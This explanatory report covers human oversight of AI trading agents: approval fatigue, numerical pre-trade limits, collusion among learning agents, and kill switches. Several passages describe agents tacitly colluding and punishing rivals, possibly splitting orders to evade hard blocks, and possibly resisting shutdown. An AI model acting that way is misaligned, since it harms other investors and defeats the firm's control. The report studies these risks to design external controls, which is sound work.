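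Other studies found a weaker effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathology, measured automation bias in about 7% of cases and found that AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies with and without the bias. The studies that found no bias had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of those that found it used paid online workers with no stake in what they judged. This is encouraging for trading desks, where the approvers are professionals with their own results at risk, but none of these experiments tested traders approving live orders.

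Software engineering is closer to tier 1 in that programmers approve an agent's actions all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of the company's coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably safe. Stronger evidence comes from a test described by the software vendor Hyrax, in which testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells the automated alternative.

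Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cited time pressure, fatigue and too much information as reasons for no longer reviewing. An approval screen that shows everything can therefore fail as badly as one that shows too little.

A second opinion may help the person reviewing a model's output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed ChatGPT's suggestions for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a colored warning light based on the combined ratings of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. A trading firm could show the component's recent hit rate and an unrelated model's forecast beside each order, though two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

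### How to tell review from reflex

An approval log looks the same whether the trader examined each order or clicked through them. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. The firm should compare these figures by order size, since two seconds may be enough to review a routine $5,000 order but is a warning sign for a $500,000 one.

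The most direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally inserting incorrect proposals and intercepting any that the reviewer approves before they reach the market. A trading firm could swap a buy for a sell, multiply a quantity by ten, use yesterday's price or repeat an order that has already traded. If all the planted errors were obvious, the test would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes.

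A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a trader catches errors. If a trader catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the trader catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A firm also has to count the sound orders that the trader rejects, because a trader who rejected every order would catch every error.

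### The arithmetic of attention

A US stock-market session lasts 6.5 hours, or 390 minutes. One person who spends two minutes on each order can review 195 orders in a session, provided they take no breaks and the orders arrive evenly. If 30 orders arrive together at the opening, the reviewer finishes the last one an hour later. A firm with 5,000 orders a day would need 26 full-time reviewers.

Firms can reduce the reviewing load by approving whole purchases instead of individual orders. Suppose a fund makes 40 purchases a day and an algorithm splits each into 25 orders. At two minutes per review, reviewing all 1,000 orders would take more than five trading sessions, while reviewing the 40 purchases would take 80 minutes. The algorithm then splits the purchases without approval, so the splitting belongs in tier 2 and needs that tier's limits.

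Whether a review is worth two minutes depends on how many errors it catches. The expected value of reviewing one order is

*f* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *f*) × *r* × *G* − *T*

where *f* is the share of faulty orders, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a faulty order, *r* the share of sound orders wrongly rejected, *G* the expected profit on a sound order and *T* the cost of the reviewer's time.

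Suppose one order in 200 is faulty and would lose $5,000, the reviewer rejects 5% of sound orders worth $150 each, and each two-minute review costs $5. If the reviewer catches 60% of faulty orders, each review gains the firm about $2.50. At 50% the firm breaks even, and at the 13.6% from the coding test it loses about $9 per review. If a faulty order could lose $500,000, even a poor reviewer would be worth the cost. But an automatic limit on order size can stop many such orders every time, without a reviewer.

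### Supervising limits instead of orders

These numbers support Breeden's judgment that a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. She was discussing agents that shop and pay as well as agents that trade, and concluded that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. One response is for people to supervise the limits and policies under which an agent acts instead of each action. For example, a trader might be unable to review 5,000 orders but could review the five rules that govern them.

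Hyrax reports that the coding agent's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. People may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them and each one matters more, but plans may also contain more to object to.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found instead that people blocked more overreach when they decided on each action separately than when they set rules first. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who decided on each action separately allowed 40.3% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and its rate of blocking overreach was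 20.1 percentage points lower.

The rules failed mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make those decisions one at a time. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw. In a third group, a model screened the actions and referred all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who still approved 46.1% of them, so good screening did not make up for weak review. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so the groups were not fully randomized.

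A trading firm can avoid the "ask" problem because many of its limits are numbers. Unlike a general rule about spending money, a limit such as "no order above $100,000" doesn't require people to judge each case. Firms can also separate the people who set a limit from those who want to exceed it. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, and says traders should not be able to override a hard block on their own. A block that traders could waive at a prompt would work like an "ask" rule.

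## What must limit a model that places orders by itself?

At tier 2, a component sends orders that nobody has approved. A mistake reaches the market unless a separate check rejects it, so the firm must set numerical limits in advance on which orders are acceptable. EU and US law require such checks on automated orders, whether ordinary code or a learned model produces them. The checks work well against orders that are too large, too numerous or badly priced, but much less well against orders that are harmful only in combination.

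### The controls in EU law

Article 15 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires five automatic controls on orders before they enter the market. The settings below are invented for a fund that buys a $50 share.

| Control | What it does | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders priced outside a set range | No purchase more than 2% above the last price |
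| Maximum order value | Blocks orders worth too much money | $100,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Blocks orders for too many shares | 2,000 shares |
| Message limit | Caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations | 50 a second |
| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on | 200 runs |

At a share price of $50, the volume limit of 2,000 shares and the value limit of $100,000 allow the same maximum order. If the price rises to $80, the value limit blocks any order above 1,250 shares. The volume limit is the stricter one for a $5 share, because 2,000 shares cost only $10,000.

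RTS 6 requires the price collar to apply to each order and over a period of time. Suppose a component pays 0.5% more than the last price each time it buys. Every purchase is within the 2% collar, but after ten purchases the price is about 5% higher. A second collar, set at 2% above the price an hour earlier, would block the fourth purchase.

ESMA expects firms to apply all five controls to every instrument they trade by algorithm, and to justify any omission in their yearly self-assessment. Firms should not rely solely on the exchange's checks. In 2024, two years after a flash crash (a sudden, brief fall in prices) hit Nordic markets, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed how firms used these controls. Most firms had them, but ESMA found that practices often differed and were "not always robust".

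### One hundred orders from one instruction

Suppose the fund tells an execution algorithm to buy 10,000 shares. The algorithm should split this instruction, called the parent order, into ten child orders of 1,000 shares each and send them to the market. Because of a fault, it loses track of what it has already bought and sends 100 of them. The fund ends up with 100,000 shares costing about $5 million, when it wanted $500,000 worth.

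With the settings in the table, all five controls can let this happen. Each child order is below 2,000 shares and $100,000. If the algorithm sends one every ten seconds, it stays far below the message limit, and 100 runs do not trigger a throttle set at 200. The collar passes every order unless the price jumps. A size limit on the original instruction would not help, because 10,000 shares was the right number.

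The fund needs to limit the combined size of the child orders to the size of their parent order. Before each child order goes out, separate software adds it to everything already sent and compares the total with the 10,000 shares in the instruction. The tenth order reaches the limit, so the software rejects the eleventh. ESMA expects firms to limit the parent order, each child order and the running total, partly to stop an algorithm stuck in a loop. A runaway algorithm of this kind cost the US broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012. The running total has to come from outside the execution algorithm, for example from the exchange's confirmations, because an algorithm that miscounts its orders would also produce the wrong total.

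The limits also allow a rough estimate of the worst immediate loss. If the collar lets the fund overpay by at most $1 a share, one order of 2,000 shares can waste $2,000. With a throttle at 200 runs, a fault could waste $400,000, but adding the running total would reduce that to $10,000. These figures exclude any later fall in the price. A $10 drop would cost the fund $100,000 if it owned 10,000 shares, so it also needs limits on its total position and losses. RTS 6 requires firms to set market and credit risk limits that reflect, among other things, their capital and their experience with algorithmic trading.

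### Hard blocks, soft blocks and exceptions

A hard block stops an order that exceeds a limit. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader can override it. The fund might set the hard block at 2,000 shares and the soft block at 1,500. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

ESMA bars traders from overriding a hard block on their own, and it also wants them to be unable to evade the block by splitting an order into smaller ones. A component trained by trial and error might learn to split orders without anyone intending it, if it finds that an order for 3,000 shares fails but two orders for 1,500 succeed. A running total also catches this.

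A firm sometimes has a good reason to send an order that its own controls have blocked, for example when a client wants to sell 15,000 shares in a single order. RTS 6 permits this temporarily, for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it. The limit of 2,000 shares still applies to the next order. For a lasting change, ESMA expects a thorough review of the limit, involving risk and compliance staff. The component has no role in either procedure, because changing its own limits is a tier 5 action.

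Soft blocks are harder to fit into tier 2, because there may be no trader to read the warning, and a warning that the component can dismiss gives no protection. The fund could instead hold every order above the soft threshold until a trader approves it, which puts those orders in tier 1. If 1% of 5,000 daily orders exceed the threshold, a trader has 50 to review, which takes 100 minutes a day at two minutes each.

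### The US market access rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers use their access. These brokers must check orders against credit and capital limits and stop erroneous ones before they reach the market. According to SEC staff's answers on the rule, they must also prevent trades in securities that a customer may not trade, restrict their systems to authorized people, and immediately report completed trades to surveillance staff.

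The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A hedge fund that trades through the broker cannot loosen them, however good its own checks are. RTS 6 similarly requires a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market to have controls separate from the client's, and only the firm may set the limits.

Individuals who connect an agent to a brokerage account depend heavily on the broker's limits. They rarely have a risk department, and any limit they write into the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it.

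### Why the limits must be outside the model

In FMSB's case of two dealers with reinforcement-learning agents, an agent treats short-term price movements as signals, even when its own trading caused them. This creates a feedback loop in which the agent buys, the price rises, and the rise leads it to buy faster. If the agent could set its own position limit based on how strong the market looked, each purchase would raise the limit. A fixed limit set outside the agent applies regardless of how the agent interprets the price.

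Training an agent to respect a limit is weaker than enforcing the limit. If designers subtract $100 from the agent's score for every order above 2,000 shares, the agent still scores best by breaking the limit when a larger order raises expected profit by $150. Stating the limit in a language model's instructions is similarly weak, because the model also reads news and other outside text, any of which can affect whether it complies.

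FMSB argues that the independence of the checks matters more as the agent's autonomy grows. ESMA recommends coding hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible, which is compatible with FMSB's view if the "algorithm" includes ordinary code around the model. A limit in that code is safe as long as the model cannot rewrite the code, but a limit that exists only in the model's weights or prompt is not a hard block.

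### Agents that trade options

Retail agents often lack such limits. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 26 systems in which a language model trades options or advises on them. These included academic and open-source projects and all eight broker interfaces they found that let agents trade options. Robinhood is one of the brokers that now allow this.

| Finding | Systems |
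|---|---|
| Can execute orders without a mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Require a person to approve every order in every configuration | 3 of 26 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit outside the model before the order goes out | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |

The remaining six either only give advice or let the model do no more than veto a trade.

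An agent that sells an option can lose far more than the order is worth, and in some cases the loss is unlimited. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares, usually 100, at a fixed price. Suppose an agent receives $100 for selling one call with a fixed price of $55. If the fund does not own the shares and the price rises to $80, it loses $2,400. At $150 it loses $9,400, and the loss has no ceiling because the share price has no maximum. Any ordinary size or value limit would let the order through because it was for a single contract worth $100. Of the 13 systems that can reach an unlimited loss, four have a size limit.

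Two of the broker products allow an unlimited loss even though the customer must approve every order. Wang and Saxena conclude that approval limits how often an agent acts without changing the possible loss on each order. They mainly propose that the broker calculate the worst possible loss before sending an order, and reject the order if that loss is unlimited or above a set amount. For an order that combines several options, the broker should also check each part alone, in case only some parts trade. Barring agents from selling uncovered options would be simpler, and would remove the unlimited loss from six of the eight broker interfaces.

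The percentages may not represent the field well, because Wang and Saxena chose nine of the 26 systems to show a variety of designs. Among the other 17, which are more representative, 13 can trade without a mandatory human step and 11 can reach an unlimited loss. One researcher scored the systems from public documents with help from language models, and a live system may have safeguards that its documents omit. The study covers no professional trading desks, and Wang and Saxena found no public report of a real loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

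### Harm within the limits

None of the 26 systems compares its market data with a second source or verifies where its news comes from. An order based on a false report can therefore pass every limit on size and loss, because those limits don't test why the component placed the order.

Other harms, such as spoofing, come from patterns across orders. In its bond-dealing case, FMSB also describes how both dealers' agents could react to the same event by withdrawing their prices. Investors who want to sell a bond would then find few buyers, and the price could drop sharply. Pre-trade limits cannot prevent this because they can only block orders, and the harm here comes from a lack of orders.

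### Two traders that learn to hold back

Collusion is another possibility. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is worth. Other participants trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price from the orders it receives. An informed trader who buys *x* shares earns (*v* − *p*) × *x*, where *v* is the true value and *p* the price. Buying more raises *p*, which reduces the profit per share for every informed trader.

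With invented numbers, suppose that a share trades at $50, is worth $51.20, and rises by $0.10 for every 1,000 shares bought.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $50.80 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $50.60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Only B holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | $50.75 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

When two traders compete, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its order alone. Both earn more if they both buy less, but each can then gain by buying more at the other's expense. Human traders might need an agreement to keep their orders small. Dou and colleagues tested whether programs could do so without one.

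They replaced the informed traders, two in the basic version, with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of estimated values for every order size in every situation. After each round it updates the entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α*, set at 0.01, is the weight on new experience, and *ρ*, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits. A situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value. With 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, each table has 46,500 entries. The programs exchange no messages and receive no information about who they are trading against. At first they try many orders at random, and over time they increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate.

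Each experiment had 1,000 separate sessions. A session ended only when every program's strategy had stayed the same for a million rounds in a row, which took about 20 million to 50 billion rounds. Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended up earning more than they would have by competing.

The programs reached this outcome in two ways. One arose where there was little random trading and many investors responded only to the price, so the last price showed whether someone had traded aggressively. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one. In effect, they punished any program that stopped holding back, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

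Where random trading dominated, a learning error led the programs to avoid large orders. A large order loses heavily if random traders push the price the same way. The program then gives that order a very low estimate and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result makes the estimate too high, but the program repeats the order and soon corrects the error. The programs therefore stop placing large orders even when these would be profitable, and they all benefit from the reduced competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

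In both cases, when there was more collusion, liquidity was lower (it was harder to trade without moving the price) and prices were further from the true value. In the example above, the price stops $0.60 short of the true value when both traders hold back, and $0.40 short when they compete. A maximum order size cannot prevent collusion of this kind, because the colluding orders are smaller than the competitive ones.

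### Is it collusion, and could it happen in practice?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection concerns what to call the result. It doesn't challenge the simulations, and other investors get the same worse prices whatever the result is called. The objection is strongest for the learning error, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge may not count as collusion under the definition used in earlier research. The legal question remains open in either case, because they also point out that antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent.

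A stronger reason for doubt is how long the training takes. At one round a second, 20 million rounds would take more than three years of US trading sessions, and 50 billion would take over 8,000 years. Firms do train such programs in simulated markets, which can run much faster, but the simulation would not include a rival's actual program. Newer methods need less time. A revised version of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work by Frick (2026) in which a modern method reached prices above the competitive level much faster than Q-learning. However, that result is for sellers setting prices, not for traders.

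*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) provides evidence closer to tier 2. Two agents each had to sell 100 shares of the same asset in ten steps, and every sale lowered the price for both. Each agent saw past prices and its own trades but not the other's. Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs for 400,000 steps each, a fiftieth of the shortest training in the earlier study. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly at the start and had lower costs than competing agents would have had.

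They then forced one agent to make a different first trade, which would have been profitable if its rival had not reacted. The rival sold faster over the next few steps, which lowered the price while the first agent still had shares to sell. In every run, the first agent lost more from this response than it had gained from the changed trade. The rival could have earned more by responding less aggressively, so the retaliation is hard to explain as ordinary profit-seeking. But the simulated market had almost no random price movement. In Dou and colleagues' model, heavy random trading prevents this kind of punishment and leaves only the learning error.

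Language-model agents may behave differently because they can talk to each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which sellers were more inclined to collude when they could communicate directly, though the tendency varied by model. A firm can block direct communication between agents, but the reinforcement-learning programs colluded without it.

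### What conduct monitoring can add

RTS 6 requires two kinds of monitoring besides the pre-trade limits. The responsible trader and an independent risk function must watch for disorderly trading while the firm trades, and they must receive alerts within five seconds of an event. A separate automated surveillance system must search all the firm's orders and trades for signs of market manipulation and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day. This system must also be able to replay past orders. Staff must report suspicious activity to compliance.

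Surveillance is well suited to detecting spoofing because the evidence is in the firm's own records. The system can look for large orders that the component repeatedly cancels just after a smaller order on the other side has traded. If the alert comes the next day, the component can repeat the pattern for the rest of the trading day. The firm could run the same test during the day and halt the component when the pattern appears, but this would produce more false alarms.

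Collusion is harder to detect because each firm sees only its own orders, and a record of 3,000-share purchases looks like caution. Exchanges and supervisors can see several firms' orders, but even matching orders don't prove collusion, since two cautious traders may have reached the same view of the market independently.

A firm can learn more by testing its component before letting it trade. It can follow Koulouris and Campajola's experiment by putting the component in a simulated market, making a rival depart from its usual behavior, and observing how the component responds. They propose checking whether the response costs the rival more than the rival gained, and whether the change in the component's trading is large enough to explain that cost. If both are true, the firm has reason to retrain the component or keep it out of the market.

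This test would miss a component whose orders are too small because of a learning error, since it does not retaliate. To find the error, the firm has to compare the component's orders with the most profitable ones it could have placed. The firm can do that in a simulation, where it knows the true value of the asset. In a live market nobody knows that value when the order goes out, so the firm can't tell an order that is too small from a prudent one.

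## How does a kill switch work, and what can it not stop?

A component can do damage with orders that all pass their limits, so the firm needs a way to stop it. Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires "kill functionality". In an emergency, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the trading venues it uses. An unexecuted order is one that has reached a venue but not yet traded, such as an offer to buy 1,000 shares at $49.90 when the price is $50. These include orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

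Article 12 covers only cancellation. A component that is still running could replace each canceled order almost immediately, so many kill switches also block new orders.

### A stop, step by step

The algorithm in the earlier example should buy 10,000 shares in orders of 1,000 but loses count of its purchases. Article 12 does not set out a procedure for stopping it, but a sensible procedure has seven steps.

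| Step | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Detect | A monitor finds that the algorithm has bought 14,000 shares and has three more orders waiting at two exchanges |
| 2. Decide | The trader on duty, or a rule set in advance, triggers the stop |
| 3. Block | Software between the algorithm and the exchanges rejects all its new orders |
| 4. Cancel | The firm asks both exchanges to cancel the three waiting orders |
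| 5. Reconcile | The exchanges confirm two cancellations and report that the third order had already traded, so the fund owns 15,000 shares |
| 6. Deal with the position | A trader decides how and when to sell the 5,000 extra shares |
| 7. Restart | An authorized person turns the algorithm back on after staff have fixed the fault and corrected its records |

The firm blocks new orders before canceling old ones because the algorithm could otherwise send more while the firm is canceling. Reconciliation is necessary because an order can trade while the cancellation request is on its way. If the fund assumed that all three cancellations had worked, it would sell only 4,000 shares and still own 1,000 too many.

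### How much gets through first

The firm can estimate how much a runaway component might trade before the stop takes effect:

exposure = order rate × order value × response time

An algorithm that sends 50 orders a second at €20,000 each adds €1 million of exposure every second, or €60 million over a response time of 60 seconds. The five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert account for €5 million of that, and the other €55 million builds up while someone reads the alert, decides and acts.

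The formula gives the maximum exposure, since some orders may not trade and purchases may offset sales. The loss is usually much smaller than the exposure. If prices move 1% against the firm, €60 million of unwanted stock costs it €600,000.

Automatic limits can act much sooner than a person. If each run of the strategy sends one order, an execution throttle set at 200 runs disables the component after four seconds, by which time it has sent €4 million in orders.

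A trader who receives an alert may want to investigate before stopping anything. Suppose that a 60-second check would cost €600,000 if the alert is real, and that stopping for a false alarm would cost €20,000 in missed trades. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, stopping at once is cheaper when

*p* × €600,000 > (1 − *p*) × €20,000

With these numbers, the trader should stop the component first and investigate afterward whenever *p* is above about 3%, even if most alerts are false.

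### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, staff at the US broker Knight Capital looked for a fault while the faulty system kept trading. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the incident. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders and sent the pieces to trading venues. A technician missed one server, which still held old code called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so orders carrying that setting started the old code on the eighth server.

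Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the router's code without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

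Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that blocked orders. Its main monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

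Knight also had no procedure for halting the router. Its technology staff tried to repair it during live trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight built up a total of $6.65 billion in positions, at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in the first second, and an automatic block tied to the limit could have ended the incident almost immediately. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, Knight would have been left with about $740 million of positions. If losses had shrunk in proportion, it would have lost about $51 million. These figures are rough because the pace was probably uneven, since the failed repair made the problem worse.

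Canceling unexecuted orders, which is all that Article 12 requires, would have helped much less. Most of the damage came from completed trades, and the router was constantly sending new orders. Some strategies in one Knight trading group shut down automatically when they hit their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

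### From one component to a whole market

A stop can be narrow or wide.

| Scope | What stops | When it is useful | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | Orders from a single model or agent | The firm knows which component is at fault | Other components may still be acting on its output |
| One strategy | Every component working toward the same trades | The fault lies in how the components interact | Another strategy may depend on the same positions |
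| One firm | All the firm's orders at every venue | The firm cannot find the source | Sound orders, including clients' orders, stop too |
| One market | Trading by many firms or by everyone | Many systems are reacting together | People who need to buy or sell cannot |

A firm can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place only if its records show which algorithm was responsible for each order. Article 12 requires firms to be able to identify that algorithm, along with the trader, desk or client. Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from, partly because the account held positions from several sources.

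When the source is unclear, the firm can stop every system that might be responsible and then restart the ones it has cleared. This can be expensive. Knight's router handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so halting it would have interrupted service for many customers, but the delay in stopping it cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute that day.

Stopping a language-model agent may seem harder. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, says that modern AI systems run across many cloud services and national borders, so they often have no single physical off-switch. It adds that these agents may resist being shut down.

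A trading firm can avoid much of this difficulty because it doesn't have to shut down the model. If every order passes through software that the agent cannot control, the firm can block the orders there. The method fails if the agent has another route to the market, such as login details for a second broker. The firm therefore has to know every credential the agent holds and be able to revoke them all. The agent must also be unable to alter the switch, which is a tier 5 restriction.

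### What remains after the stop

A kill switch does not reverse completed trades. In the example, even if the stop works perfectly, the fund still owns 5,000 extra shares and loses $10,000 if the price falls by $2 before anyone sells them.

The stop can leave a fund with more risk than if the component had finished trading. Suppose a component is meant to buy $1 million of shares and sell $1 million of index futures, which offset the loss if the whole market falls. The switch takes effect after the component has bought all the shares but sold only $400,000 of futures. The remaining $600,000 of shares is unhedged, and a 3% fall in the market costs the fund about $18,000 that the full hedge would have covered. Options are harder still, because a fund that has sold them may need to adjust its hedge continually as prices move.

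Selling the unwanted shares also lowers their price. If every 1,000 shares sold lowers the price by $0.10, selling 5,000 takes it from $50 to $49.50. The fund receives about $49.75 a share on average, so the drop costs it $1,250. Selling 100,000 shares would lower the price by $10 and cost $500,000. The cost is 400 times as high for 20 times as many shares because each sale lowers the price for all the later ones. Selling more slowly gives other buyers time to arrive but leaves the fund exposed for longer.

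Knight's positions were large enough for this to matter. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. To close those positions quickly, it would have had to trade just as heavily in the other direction.

### Cancel everything, or only what adds risk?

Cancelling every open order is simple and doesn't require knowing what the firm owns. But it also removes useful orders, such as the second half of a hedge or a stop-loss order, which sells a holding if the price falls to a set level. A firm that cancels everything during a sharp fall may remove its own protection against further losses.

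The alternative is to block only orders that add risk. A fund that owns 15,000 shares could still sell them but not buy more. The fund can then reduce its position while the component is restricted, but this requires accurate, current records.

The control has to count orders that are still waiting to trade, as well as check each new order. Suppose the fund owns 1,000 shares and a faulty component sends five orders to sell 1,000 each. Any one of them would reduce the position to zero, but all five would leave the fund owing 4,000 shares. Checking futures separately from shares creates the opposite problem, because a sale of index futures that offsets the shares would look like a new risk.

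The choice depends on what has failed. If a component works correctly but has lost too much money, blocking only risk-adding orders is usually better because the firm can still trust the component to sell. A loss threshold could also restore human approval without stopping the component. If the component or the position data may be wrong, full cancellation is safer. At Knight, both the router and the monitoring tool were unreliable, so a control that relied on them to identify bad orders could have let some through.

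After a full cancellation, a person can place the protective orders again by hand. The firm should keep a list of hedges and stop-losses outside the trading system, since staff may not be able to get it from a system they have just shut off.

### Protection that is off can look like protection that has not fired

A log with no stop-loss sales could mean either that prices never reached the set levels or that the stop-loss function was not working.

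In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) report an example from their own company, Hygentra. They examined 2,627 trades that four AI agents made between February and August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. Most of the trades were simulated at live prices, but from July 21 the agents also placed real orders. A language model chose each trade and its stop-loss level, and separate software, the engine, was supposed to close the position when the price reached that level.

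From August 13 to 25, the engine's stop-losses and take-profits (orders that close a trade once it has earned a set amount) were disabled because someone had changed a setting during a move to new infrastructure. The agents kept declaring a stop-loss for each trade, so their instructions still looked safe. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on each of two days in this period, and stop-losses are important during such rises for anyone betting on a fall. Background jobs, which compare the company's records with those of the exchange, closed 30 positions in place of the normal rules.

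The outage happened to improve the results. One agent's percentage returns on each trade added up to a gain of 9.9 points over the whole study, but to a loss of 4.7 points without the 30 affected trades. Someone who looked only at profit would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

Another problem with the restart, according to Naja and colleagues, was that the engine recorded outdated stop-losses at their declared levels. If the market had already moved past a level, the log would show a smaller loss than the fund could have achieved by selling at the current price.

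A firm could have detected this outage from the missing stop-loss sales. Between 55% and 84% of each agent's trades ended in a stop-loss, or roughly eight a day across the four agents. A full day without any would have been a good reason to check the engine.

That method does not work for a kill switch, because a firm may use one less than once a year and a long silence is normal. The firm has to test the switch instead. For example, it could have a component place a very small order far from the current price, then trigger the switch for that component and confirm with the exchange that the order is gone. It should then have the component try to send another order and check that the software rejects it. A status light that reads "enabled" is weaker evidence, because it may show only that someone turned the setting on. The firm should repeat the test after every software change, since both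 Knight's failure and the Hygentra outage began with one.

### A switch for the whole market

One firm's kill switch does little if systems at many firms sell at the same time. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch or similar safeguard that would restrict or halt trading if faults in AI models caused a crash. She described it as a subject for research and did not announce a plan. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which simulates a market with AI agents as portfolio managers. One aim is to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many agents make the same trade at once.

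*Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reported in late September on the call by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee judged that agentic AI still had a limited role in the most important financial functions, and wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

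Exchanges already have circuit breakers, which might halt everyone's trading in a share after it falls 10%, whether people or programs caused the fall. A kill switch for AI trading could require much more information than a circuit breaker does.

| | Firm's kill switch | Exchange circuit breaker | Possible market-wide AI switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision or limit inside the firm | A price movement above a set size | Not settled, perhaps evidence that AI models are at fault |
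| Who stops | One firm, or part of it | Everyone trading the share or market | Not settled, perhaps everyone or only AI agents |
| Information needed | Which orders belong to the firm or component | The price | Possibly the cause of the fall and the source of each order |

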